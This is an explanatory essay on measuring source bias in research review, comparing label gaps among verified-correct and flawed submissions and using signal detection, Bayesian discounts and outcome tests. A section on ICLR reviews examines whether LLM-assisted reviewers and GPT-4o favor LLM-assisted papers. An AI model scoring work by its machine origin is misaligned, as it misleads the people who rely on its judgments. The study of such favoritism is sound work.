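# Testing for Source Bias in Research Review by Comparing Only Work of Known Correctness

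## Why a lower score for AI-labeled work does not by itself show bias

Source bias in research review is the tendency of reviewers to score work by who or what produced it, apart from what it contains. Reviewers may distrust work from an unknown university, a junior author or, increasingly, an AI system. Suppose a conference sends the same AI-written paper to two groups of reviewers. The first group isn't told who or what wrote it and gives it an average score of 6.5 out of 10. The second group sees a label saying that an AI system wrote it and gives it an average of 5.5.

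That line is a *source label*, which is what a reviewer is told about who or what produced a submission, whether or not it is true. The 6.5 is the *blind score*, the score from reviewers who are told nothing about the source. The *label gap* is the mean score with the label shown minus the mean blind score, here −1.0. If reviewers were randomly assigned to see the label or not, and there were enough of them, the label caused the gap, because nothing else about the paper changed.

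Reviewers may give AI-labeled work a lower score because they are prejudiced. They may dislike AI-written research or think it illegitimate, and mark it down whatever its content. Or they may believe that AI-written papers contain more errors, such as bugs in the analysis code or results that nobody could reproduce. A reviewer with only the manuscript cannot rerun the experiments, so some doubt always remains, and it is reasonable to have more doubt about a paper from a source that errs more often. Few people would call editors prejudiced for reading a manuscript more warily when it comes from a laboratory with two retractions.

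Both explanations predict a 6.5 without the label and a 5.5 with it. The size of the drop does not distinguish them either, because one point may be too much or too little depending on how often papers from that source turn out to be wrong. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know whether the paper is correct. If its main result fails when someone reruns the code, the reviewers who saw the label gave the more accurate score, perhaps because the label made them look harder. If the result holds up, the label led them to score a sound paper one point too low.

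The figures in this example are invented. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) knew of no study that had tested whether a statement about AI use alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They ran a similar experiment on AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference that requires authors to say how they used AI, and changed only the AI-use statement. Six AI models then rated the papers on the review form's scale of 0 to 10. Every model gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said no AI had been used, with differences ranging from 0.22 to 4.12 points. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, lowered ratings significantly for three of the six models. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research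 made no significant difference. Because the papers were compared with versions that claimed no AI use, rather than versions with no statement, part of the difference could come from higher ratings for that claim.

Leysen and colleagues call any change in rating caused by the statement alone a disclosure bias. They consider the objection that doubt about AI-run experiments may be justified, and answer that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data, whereas these reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. They also ask whether a paper should score lower because a master's student collected the data. Their argument is strong against a reviewer who could have checked but didn't. It is weaker here because the models received only the paper, with no code or data to check. No one established which of the 150 papers were correct either, so the lower ratings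 could still reflect prejudice, caution or both.

### Comparing like with like

Under the proposal for separating bias from real differences in quality, experimenters first determine which submissions are right by replicating the study, auditing the code, or planting errors in work they already know to be sound. *Verified correctness* is a finding, reached without using the review scores, that a submission's main result is right or flawed. Experimenters then compute the label gap separately for correct and flawed submissions, so they never compare a sound paper with a flawed one.

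The claim that any penalty remaining when only correct papers are compared is bias needs to be tested, and it depends on what "bias" means. The argument for it is that a source's higher error rate cannot justify a low score for a paper that contains no error, so the gap must come from the reviewers.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which texts a large language model (LLM) had helped to write. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. These reviewers saw no label like the one in the opening example, because reviewing was double-blind and the papers were classified afterwards, though some reviewers may have guessed from the prose. Much of the gap may be a *composition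 effect*, the part of a score difference between sources that arises because one source submits more flawed work. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

Sharma and colleagues then compared papers of similar quality, much as the proposal recommends. Human reviewers still scored LLM-assisted work about one point lower among the weakest papers, but almost no lower among the strongest. But the study measured quality by a single human review, picked at random and held out of the comparison. If reviewers dislike prose that sounds machine-written, that dislike also lowers the held-out score and pushes sound papers into the weak group. One review is also a noisy measure, and two papers that score 3 can differ a good deal in merit. Using a replication or a planted error avoids the first problem because it does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the paper.

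### Two meanings of bias

In one sense, a reviewer is biased if they give equally correct papers different scores, whatever their reasons. If a correct paper gets 6.5 without a label and 5.5 with one, it loses a point for something other than an error. Leysen and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, although they held the paper constant without verifying that it was correct.

In the other sense, a reviewer is biased if they lower a score by more than the source's record warrants. A reviewer who knows how often a source errs, and who cannot fully check a paper, may lower the score of every paper from that source by a suitable amount, including papers that later prove correct. This reviewer scores equally correct work differently without misjudging the source. The experimenters have the replication result, but the reviewer did not have it when scoring the paper.

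A reviewer who ignores source labels treats equally correct papers equally, but can still be biased in the sense of overrating one source's papers on average. This happens when that source errs more often and its errors are hard to spot.

If bias means unequal treatment of equally correct work, a leftover penalty is bias almost by definition, provided the verification is sound and the blind reviewers really were blind. The penalty does not by itself show that reviewers hold false beliefs about AI. Showing that also requires knowing the source's error rate and how much of the work the reviewers were able to check. A venue worried about fairness to individual authors may care mostly about equal treatment, while one that wants to know whether its reviewers hold false beliefs needs to compare the penalty with the source's record.

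### Trust after people disclose AI use

Most experiments on AI labels don't measure whether the work is correct. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports one of the larger sets, thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The experiments measured how participants' trust in a person or firm changed when they learned that it had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when participants were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output.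 *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which describes these experiments as preregistered, found no AI penalty among 447 software engineers.

In a University of Arizona summary of their work, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and work looks less legitimate when AI supplies it. A later preprint, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, likewise points to departures from human-centered norms that people take for granted. If this explanation is right, trust should drop even when everyone knows the work is correct, which would make the drop prejudice in the ordinary sense.

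Some of the findings suggest that concern about accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss of trust. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, which bears on the honesty of the person who hid it but not on the accuracy of the work. According to Butler and colleagues, Schilke and Reimann also argue that people trust a human who discloses AI use less than an AI agent that does the same task alone. Fear of machine errors can hardly explain that, since the human might catch some of them.

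Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM or Human?* that, in these experiments, trust fell less among people who viewed AI positively or were confident in its accuracy. People who expect fewer errors from AI have less reason to lower their trust, so at least part of the drop may reflect beliefs about error rates, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

The trust ratings cannot show how large each part is, because they measure confidence in a professor or a firm, not the score of a piece of work. Nobody can say whether a 16% drop is too large or too small without knowing how often the AI misgrades. Glessmer (2025), in reading notes on the article, likens the effect to what happens when authors declare a conflict of interest. The comparison is useful because such declarations are often meant to lower readers' trust. Readers learn who paid for a drug trial so that they can read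 it with more care.

Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment shows that the result depends on which scores are compared. They asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate abstracts that were human-written, LLM-generated, or human-written and then edited by an LLM. One group was told which kind it was reading, and the other had to guess. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, LLM-generated abstracts averaged 0.51 in the guessing group and 0.54 in the informed group, while human-written abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.78. LLM-generated abstracts therefore went from the most trusted kind to the least trusted, even though their own average did not fall. These averages are uncertain because there were so few readers, and the guessing group was not fully blind because it had to consider whether a machine wrote each abstract.

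### Blind votes on edited abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to research review, with abstracts, reviewers and accept-or-reject votes. The researchers took 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had the language model GPT-4o write a second abstract for each. They recruited 297 people with a computer science background to act as authors. Each author edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if the reviewers accepted one of them, chosen at random. The experiment independently varied whether the abstract was the human original or the AI version and whether the author learned its source.

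This produced 891 edited abstracts. Three reviewers from a pool of 159 compared each one with the original abstract on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and the majority decided. Hazra and colleagues never told the reviewers whether a human or an AI had written the text the author started from.

| Abstract given to the author | Author told its source | Mean size of edits (characters) | Acceptance rate |
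|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 0.730 |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 0.736 |
| AI-generated | No | 245 | 0.706 |
| AI-generated | Yes | 211 | 0.773 |

Labeling human text as human-written led authors to edit it less (p = 0.045). They also edited AI text less when they knew its source, but that drop was smaller and could be chance (p = 0.176). Acceptance rates barely changed. The largest difference was a rise from 0.706 to 0.773 for AI text when authors knew its source, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing effort explains part of this rise, since more heavily edited abstracts did better. But authors who knew they had AI text made smaller edits on average, which should have lowered acceptance. If the rise is real, it probably has more to do with which edits they made than with how much they edited.

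Reviewers who did not know the source accepted the edited AI text about as often as human text, so they did not mark it down noticeably. All four acceptance rates in the table are blind scores in the sense used here. The difference between 0.773 and 0.706 comes from a label that the authors saw, which affected the reviewers' votes only through changes in the text. How the same reviewers would have voted on text labeled "AI-generated" is unknown, because Hazra and colleagues deliberately withheld that label to keep beliefs about AI abstracts from affecting the votes.

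The experiment also included no flawed research. Hazra and colleagues chose published papers to study writing quality separately from research quality, and reviewers judged whether each abstract did justice to the original. If an edit introduced a false claim, a reviewer might have rejected the abstract because of it or might have missed it, and the acceptance rates do not distinguish the two. The payment scheme also rewarded agreement rather than catching false claims. Most reviewers could earn an extra $8 if their score on a randomly chosen abstract fell within ten points of the median of three reviewers' scores, so three reviewers who all missed the same mistake could still earn the bonus.

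## How to compute the label gap among correct and among flawed submissions

Once a set of submissions is sorted into correct and flawed ones, computing each group's label gap takes only averages and subtraction.

Write R(l, y) for the mean score that submissions of correctness y receive under label l. Here l is B for blind review, A for an AI label and H for a human label, while y is 1 for a correct submission and 0 for a flawed one. The *conditional label gap* is the label gap computed separately among correct and among flawed submissions, so it consists of two numbers:

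D1 = R(A, 1) − R(B, 1)

D0 = R(A, 0) − R(B, 0)

A D1 of −1.0 means the AI label lowers a correct submission's score by one point on average. Experimenters should first average the scores each submission received under each label, and then average across submissions. Otherwise a paper with ten reviews counts ten times as much as a paper with one.

### Scoring the same submissions with and without a label

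In the cleanest design, every submission goes to both labeled and blind review, and chance decides which reviewers see the label. The share of correct submissions, p, is then the same under both conditions, and the gap over all submissions together is

pooled gap = p × D1 + (1 − p) × D0

Splitting the papers by correctness shows which ones lose points because of the label. The split removes no confounding, because random assignment has already ruled out differences between the papers. Suppose half the submissions are correct and the label lowers the mean score by one point. Every paper may have lost one point, or the flawed papers may have lost two points and the correct ones none, or the reverse. An editor might welcome a label that helps reviewers catch flawed papers, but not one that lowers the scores of correct papers.

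In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with comments on news articles instead of research. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization, according to expert-validated annotations. Each of 505 participants read 32 comments, all under the same label or all without one, and rated their logical accuracy from 1 to 5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the labels carried no real information.

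| Label shown | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Readers rated AI-labeled comments much as they rated unlabeled ones. Compared with the blind ratings, D1 for the AI label is −0.06 and D0 is +0.13, and neither is significant. But readers rated comments with fallacies almost a full point higher when they thought a human had written them. Without a blind group, Nahar and colleagues would have had to compare the AI label with the human label, and the resulting gaps of +0.04 among sound comments and −0.82 among flawed ones would have looked like a heavy penalty on flawed AI work. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about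 three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of less careful reading.

The pooled gap between the AI and human labels depends on the share of flawed items the experimenters include. It is −0.39 with half the comments flawed, but the same ratings would have produced a gap of −0.05 if only one comment in ten had contained a fallacy. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that fallacies are probably rarer in real comment sections. D1 and D0 do not depend on the share of flawed items, unless that share changes how suspiciously people read.

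### Reading the two gaps

If the AI label lowers the scores of only flawed papers, it increases the difference between the scores of correct and flawed papers. Reviewers have probably read the AI papers more carefully, and no one who wrote a correct paper is worse off. But reviewers may be holding AI papers to a higher standard than human ones, as the comparison with the human label suggests. In that case, a venue could ask reviewers to read human papers with the same care.

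A penalty on correct work alone is more worrying, because it lowers the scores of sound papers and makes reviewers worse at separating good work from bad. Reviewers may find a strong result hard to believe when it comes from an AI system. But the scale can also produce this pattern. If blind reviewers already give flawed papers the lowest score, 1 out of 10, the AI label can't lower it further, and a general dislike of AI work will show up only among the correct papers.

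Nahar and colleagues had three language models rate the same comments, and the average ratings weakly fit this pattern. The AI label lowered GPT-5.2's mean rating from 3.52 to 3.23 for sound comments and from 2.72 to 2.58 for flawed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean fell from 2.94 to 2.67 for sound comments and from 2.20 to 2.18 for flawed ones. None of these drops was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they could be due to chance.

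Researchers need to test D1 − D0 directly, usually as the interaction between label and correctness in a regression. Even if D1 had been significant and D0 had not, that would not have shown that the two differ. The effect of the labels clearly differed between sound and flawed comments for the human participants (p < 0.001), but not for the language models.

If the label lowers scores by about the same amount for correct and flawed papers, reviewers have marked down labeled papers regardless of their content. D1 and D0 do not show whether the reason was prejudice or caution.

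### Stricter reviewers and less discerning reviewers

The two gaps can be misleading when reviewers vote to accept or reject. Suppose blind reviewers accept 70% of correct submissions and 30% of flawed ones, and reviewers who see an AI label accept 50% and 15%. D1 is −20 percentage points and D0 is −15. Most of the change comes from a higher bar for acceptance, even though the label seems to have hurt correct work more and left reviewers worse at telling correct work from flawed work.

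Signal detection theory separates these two changes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In research review, the evidence is the reviewer's impression of a paper, and the reviewer accepts every paper whose impression is favorable enough to exceed the threshold. Correct papers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of correct and flawed papers, in units of the spread within each group. A reviewer with a high d′ is good at telling correct papers from flawed ones. The measure c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive c means a strict reviewer.

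d′ = z(share of correct work accepted) − z(share of flawed work accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct work accepted) + z(share of flawed work accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, 30% becomes −0.52 and 15% becomes −1.04. For the blind reviewers, d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. For the reviewers who saw the label, d′ is 1.04 and c is 0.52, so they are considerably stricter than the blind reviewers but discriminate about as well. If they had accepted 50% of correct papers and still 30% of flawed ones, d′ would have halved to 0.52.

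If half the submissions are correct, greater strictness raises the share of accepted papers that are correct from 70% to 77%, but reviewers now reject 50% of the correct papers instead of 30%.

In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the available experiments on Bad News, an online game meant to help people recognize fake news. They found that, in all but two cases, players became more inclined to call news false without getting better at telling true from false. A warning label on AI work could likewise make reviewers stricter without making them better at telling correct work from flawed work.

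The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions vary as much among flawed papers as among correct ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model that lets the two spreads differ, which can change the conclusion. Impressions of flawed papers might vary more, because some errors are glaring and others well hidden. If their spread is 1.5 times that of correct papers, and discrimination is the distance between the two averages divided by the root mean square of the two spreads, the acceptance rates above imply that discrimination improved from 1.03 to 1.22. If impressions of correct papers vary more by the same factor, discrimination fell from 1.03 to 0.81.

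Accept-or-reject votes at a single threshold cannot show which spread is larger, but numerical scores can help. Each cutoff on the scale gives an acceptance rate for correct papers and another for flawed papers, and plotting these pairs gives a curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct paper scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. Experimenters can compare this area between labeled and blind reviews without assuming anything about the spreads.

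### Comparing AI work with human work

Outside an experiment, the papers with an AI label are usually different papers from those with a human one. Let pA be the share of AI papers that are correct and pH the share of human papers that are. Without blind scores, D1 and D0 have to compare AI papers with human papers of the same correctness, so that D1 is R(A, 1) − R(H, 1) and D0 is R(A, 0) − R(H, 0). The difference between the two overall averages is then

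raw gap = pA × D1 + (1 − pA) × D0 + (pA − pH) × [R(H, 1) − R(H, 0)]

The last term is the composition effect. It equals the difference in the share of correct papers times the point difference between correct and flawed human work.

Suppose reviewers give human papers 7 when they are correct and 4 when they are flawed, and 80% of human papers are correct. The average human paper then scores 6.4. AI papers get 0.4 points less when correct and 0.2 less when flawed, and only half of them are correct, so they average 5.2. The raw gap is −1.2. The composition effect, which is the part of the gap due to fewer AI papers being correct, is (0.5 − 0.8) × (7 − 4), or −0.9. The remaining −0.3 comes from lower scores for equally correct work, so three quarters of the gap would persist if reviewers scored such work identically.

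The exact division depends on which group serves as the standard. If the composition effect uses the 2.8 points that separate correct from flawed AI papers, it comes to −0.84 and leaves −0.36. Economists face the same ambiguity when they divide a gap between two groups into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how others treat them. *Complementarity in Demand-side Variables and Educational Participation* (2023) notes that the standard method, from 1973, can be computed with either group's coefficients. It is therefore best to report D1 and D0 themselves, which do not depend on this choice.

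Economists have also compared people who are alike in the characteristic a decision is supposed to depend on. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured whether judges treat people with the same "true type" differently depending on their identity. They did not know everyone's true type, so they used the nearly random assignment of judges to make up for the missing information. In research review, a replication or code audit can show directly whether a submission is correct, though the verification itself may contain errors.

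### Separating the label from the writing

Comparing only correct papers removes the composition effect, but correct AI papers may still read differently from correct human papers. Reviewers might find the AI papers bland or unusually clear. If D1 compares these two groups, it combines the effect of the label with the effect of the text.

*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) summarizes a framework by Bohren and colleagues that makes the same distinction for people with equal qualifications. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment when a person's group changes and everything else the evaluator sees stays the same. Systemic discrimination comes from differences in the other things the evaluator sees. An experimenter can easily put either label on any text, but it is hard to change a person's group while holding their history fixed.

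Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with 100 pieces of relationship advice, half by people and half by GPT-4. In their second experiment, 500 participants rated texts on a scale of 1 to 5 after learning, truthfully or not, that a human or an AI had written them. These were the mean ratings for overall quality:

| Actual writer | Human label | AI label | Effect of the AI label |
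|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.28 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.95 | −0.18 |

Festor and colleagues' full table shows that the AI label lowered ratings for both kinds of text (p = 0.002). The penalty looks larger for human texts, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.096). GPT-4's advice lost 0.18 points under the AI label, but readers rated it 0.46 points higher than human advice when both had the human label. If they had used only truthful labels, Festor and colleagues would have found that AI advice scored 0.28 points higher (3.95 versus 3.67) and seen no sign of a label penalty.

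This kind of test works only if the label is noticeable. In one study's first experiment, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions, and the label's effect on quality did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of style. The researchers took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. They asked 556 people which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels.

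If the study had used only correct labels, the two writers would have seemed evenly matched, although blind readers slightly preferred GPT-4. But each labeled pair had one AI label and one human label, so we can't tell from the choices whether readers were marking AI down or humans up. The human label also named Queneau, whose reputation may have helped the passages labeled as his. Haverals and Martin tested more neutral labels only with AI models as judges, and the models still favored the passage with the human label.

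Neither experiment had an answer key, because advice and literary style have no right or wrong answers. A test of research review would need correct and flawed papers from both sources, and would show each paper with an AI label, with a human label, and with no label. That makes twelve combinations, and the test needs enough submissions to fill them. The penalty on correct AI papers is then the amount by which the AI label lowers those papers' scores.

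### LLM-assisted reviews of LLM-assisted papers

A composition effect can also look like favoritism. Sharma and colleagues examined whether reviewers who use an LLM favor papers whose authors used one. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviewers scored human papers (those with little sign of LLM use) 0.25 points higher than human reviewers did. They scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, an apparent favoritism of 0.38 points. Adjusting for research area barely changed this difference.

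Sharma and colleagues then compared the two reviews of each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency shrank to 0.096 points (p = 0.058). This comparison holds the paper fixed, but a composition effect can remain if LLM-assisted reviewers are lenient toward weak papers in general, because LLM-assisted papers are more often weak.

To check this, they used each paper's held-out human review to sort the papers into four groups, with scores of 3 or lower, 5, 6, and 8 or higher. In the lowest group, LLM-assisted reviews scored papers 0.4 to 0.5 points above human reviews, and the difference shrank to almost nothing for better papers. By their counts, about 52% of the LLM-assisted papers were in the lowest group, against about 28% of the human ones. If LLM-assisted reviewers added 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to the rest, this imbalance alone would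 make them appear to favor LLM-assisted papers by 0.11 points, slightly more than the 0.096 observed.

The mechanism is clearer in reviews that GPT-4o wrote without a human, where nearly all the ratings were 6 or 7. A reviewer who gives every paper 6.5 favors no group, but those ratings exceed human ratings most for whichever group humans rate lowest. At ICLR 2025, GPT-4o's ratings exceeded human reviewers' ratings by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and 1.62 points for human papers. Among accepted papers, the two differences were almost equal.

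When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper within each quality group, the extra kindness ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 and was never significant. General leniency toward weak papers explains much of the original 0.38, but some favoritism may remain, although they conclude that it was spurious. The top group had only 29 LLM-assisted papers and the two middle groups had 66 and 65, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Regressions comparing different papers within the middle groups still found a significant extra kindness of about 0.5.

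The result for accepted papers is also weak evidence. Among them, the extra kindness fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant. But acceptance depends heavily on the ratings, so accepted papers have similar ratings, which tends to shrink any difference between groups.

Sorting papers by a single review is weaker than sorting them by verified correctness, even if the reviewer has no prejudice, because sorting mistakes leave part of the composition effect in place. In the earlier example, 50% of AI papers and 80% of human papers are correct. Suppose a held-out reviewer recognizes correct and flawed papers 80% of the time. Among the papers this reviewer calls correct, 80% of the AI papers and 94% of the human papers are correct. Among those the reviewer calls flawed, 20% of the AI papers and 50% of the human papers are correct. If correct work scores three points higher than flawed work, the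 composition effect is −0.42 among the papers called correct and −0.9 among those called flawed, the same as before sorting.

A review score also measures more than correctness. A reviewer may give a 3 to a sound paper that seems dull or unoriginal and an 8 to an exciting one with a bug in its code. Sorting by score puts the sound paper in the low-scoring group and the flawed one in the high-scoring group, so the label gap within each group is still computed over a mix of correct and flawed papers.

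## When a penalty on correct work comes from accurate beliefs

Reviewers don't know which papers are correct, so they score each one partly on how confident they are in its result after checking for mistakes. If papers from one source, such as AI, are wrong more often, a sensible reviewer will have less confidence in all of that source's papers, including the correct ones. Correct AI papers can therefore lose points even when reviewers have no prejudice and no false beliefs.

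### Scoring papers by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose that 80% of human papers and 50% of AI papers at a venue are correct, and that reviewers know this. They check each paper as well as the manuscript allows. Correct papers pass the check 90% of the time and flawed papers 40% of the time, whoever wrote them. A reviewer who starts with a belief p that a paper is correct should end with the belief

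after a pass: 0.9p ÷ [0.9p + 0.4(1 − p)]

after a fail: 0.1p ÷ [0.1p + 0.6(1 − p)]

A human paper that passes is therefore correct with probability 0.90, and a human paper that fails is correct with probability 0.40. For AI papers, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.14. Nine in ten correct papers pass, so the average belief in a correct human paper is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.85. For a correct AI paper it is 0.64. Blind reviewers cannot tell the two sources apart, so if each source supplies half the papers, they start with a 0.65 probability that any given paper is correct.

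| Label shown | Starting belief | After a pass | After a fail | Average, correct papers | Average, flawed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| AI | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If each reviewer's score is ten times their belief, the AI label lowers the average score of a correct AI paper from 7.5 to 6.4. This drop is a *warranted discount*, the drop that accurate beliefs about a source's error rate would produce in a reviewer who cannot fully check the work. An *excess discount* is any drop beyond that. The excess discount here is zero, so a penalty that remains among correct papers is not necessarily bias, if "bias" means prejudice or false belief.

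The labeled scores are more accurate on average. Reviewers who see the AI label give AI papers a mean score of 5.0, which matches the 50% that are correct. Blind reviewers give the same papers a mean of 6.1, and they give human papers 6.9 when 8.0 would be accurate.

How much reviewers should discount AI papers depends on how well they can check them. If reviewers learned nothing from the manuscript, they would give every human paper a 0.80 probability of being correct and every AI paper 0.50. If they could rerun the code, and correct papers passed 99% of the time and flawed ones 5%, the average probability they gave a correct paper would be 0.98 for human work and 0.94 for AI work. A large penalty is therefore easier to justify when reviewers have only the text than when they also have the data, the code and time to run it.

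### Unequal treatment of equal work

The reviewers in this example still treat equally correct papers unequally, so they fail a standard that researchers in algorithmic fairness call *equalized odds*. Decisions meet this standard if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each decision, regardless of group. In research review, that means accepting correct AI papers as often as correct human papers, and flawed AI papers as often as flawed human papers.

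Accurate reviewers can fail this standard badly. Suppose a venue accepts any paper that its reviewer thinks is at least 75% likely to be correct. It accepts 90% of correct human papers but no AI papers, because the reviewer gives even an AI paper that passes the check only a 69% chance of being correct. A correct AI-assisted paper therefore has no chance of acceptance, because other people's AI-assisted results are often wrong.

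The same problem arises in bail decisions, where more is at stake. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied how New York City judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges' only legal aim is to release most people while limiting misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime. They released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points came from treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently, and the rest reflected differences in misconduct risk.

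Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated each group's average risk using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants from each group would be close to the group's average risk. No judge was that lenient, so they extrapolated from judges with high release rates. Using a further model, they attributed the unequal treatment to both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging people by their group's average.

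Arnold and colleagues count both as discrimination because they follow the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns a policy's effects rather than anyone's intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Under later rulings, even a job-related rule can be illegal if another reasonable rule would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

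A research venue whose reviewers discount AI papers only as much as their higher error rate warrants could likewise ask authors for code and logs. This would shrink the penalty on correct papers without letting in more flawed ones. If the venue could do this with little effort and doesn't, authors of correct AI papers have a fair complaint even though no reviewer is prejudiced.

### Comparing correctness at the same score

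An *outcome test* reverses the comparison. It takes papers that received the same score or decision and compares how often those from each source turned out to be correct. If reviewers hold AI papers to a higher standard, AI papers that score 7 should be correct more often than human papers that score 7. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) describes how earlier studies used this idea to look for bias among journal editors and referees. They took papers that had received similar decisions and compared later citations across different groups of authors.

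The Bayesian reviewers pass an outcome test based on scores. Papers they score at 9 are correct 90% of the time and papers they score at 4 are correct 40% of the time, so nobody gets a lower score than the evidence supports. Arnold and colleagues point out that outcome tests cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination. This is a serious limitation when looking for unequal treatment, but it is useful when the aim is to exclude warranted discounts.

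Accept-or-reject decisions make outcome tests harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers accept any paper they think is at least 60% likely to be correct. They accept every paper that passes the check, and 90% of the accepted human papers are correct, compared with 69% of the accepted AI papers. The outcome test suggests that they were more lenient with AI papers, although they used the same threshold for both. Now suppose they dislike AI work and secretly require 65% for AI papers. They accept the same papers as before, so the test still seems to show favoritism toward AI.

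Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Most accepted papers are well above the bar, so their average quality is little evidence of where the bar is. An experimenter can locate the bar only from papers close to it, and needs the scores and the acceptance rule to identify those papers. Numerical scores help because they allow comparisons at many points on the scale.

Equalized odds and the outcome test also conflict with each other. Let p be the share of a source's papers that are correct, m1 the average belief that reviewers hold about its correct papers, and m0 the average belief about its flawed papers. If papers with a given score are correct equally often for both sources, and scores equal beliefs that match the true frequencies, the source's average score must equal its share of correct papers:

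p = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

which rearranges to

m0 ÷ (1 − m1) = p ÷ (1 − p)

The right side is 4 for human papers and 1 for AI papers. The left side must differ too, so m1 and m0 cannot both be the same for the two sources. They could both be the same only if the sources had equal error rates or reviewers judged perfectly, with m1 equal to 1 and m0 equal to 0.

If reviewers instead ignore the label and accept whatever passes the check, they treat correct human and AI papers the same, and likewise flawed ones. But then 90% of accepted human papers are correct, compared with 69% of accepted AI papers. A venue cannot remove one disparity without creating the other, so it has to decide which matters more. The comparison at equal scores is more useful for detecting prejudice, because an accurate and unprejudiced reviewer passes it.

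### False beliefs that look like dislike

A reviewer can fail the outcome test without disliking AI. Suppose a reviewer believes that only 30% of AI papers are correct, when the true figure is 50%. Applying Bayes' rule, the reviewer gives correct AI papers an average score of 4.5. That is 3.0 points below the blind score of 7.5, of which 1.1 are warranted and 1.9 are excess. Another reviewer, who knows the true figure but takes 1.9 points off every AI paper out of distaste, gives correct ones the same average.

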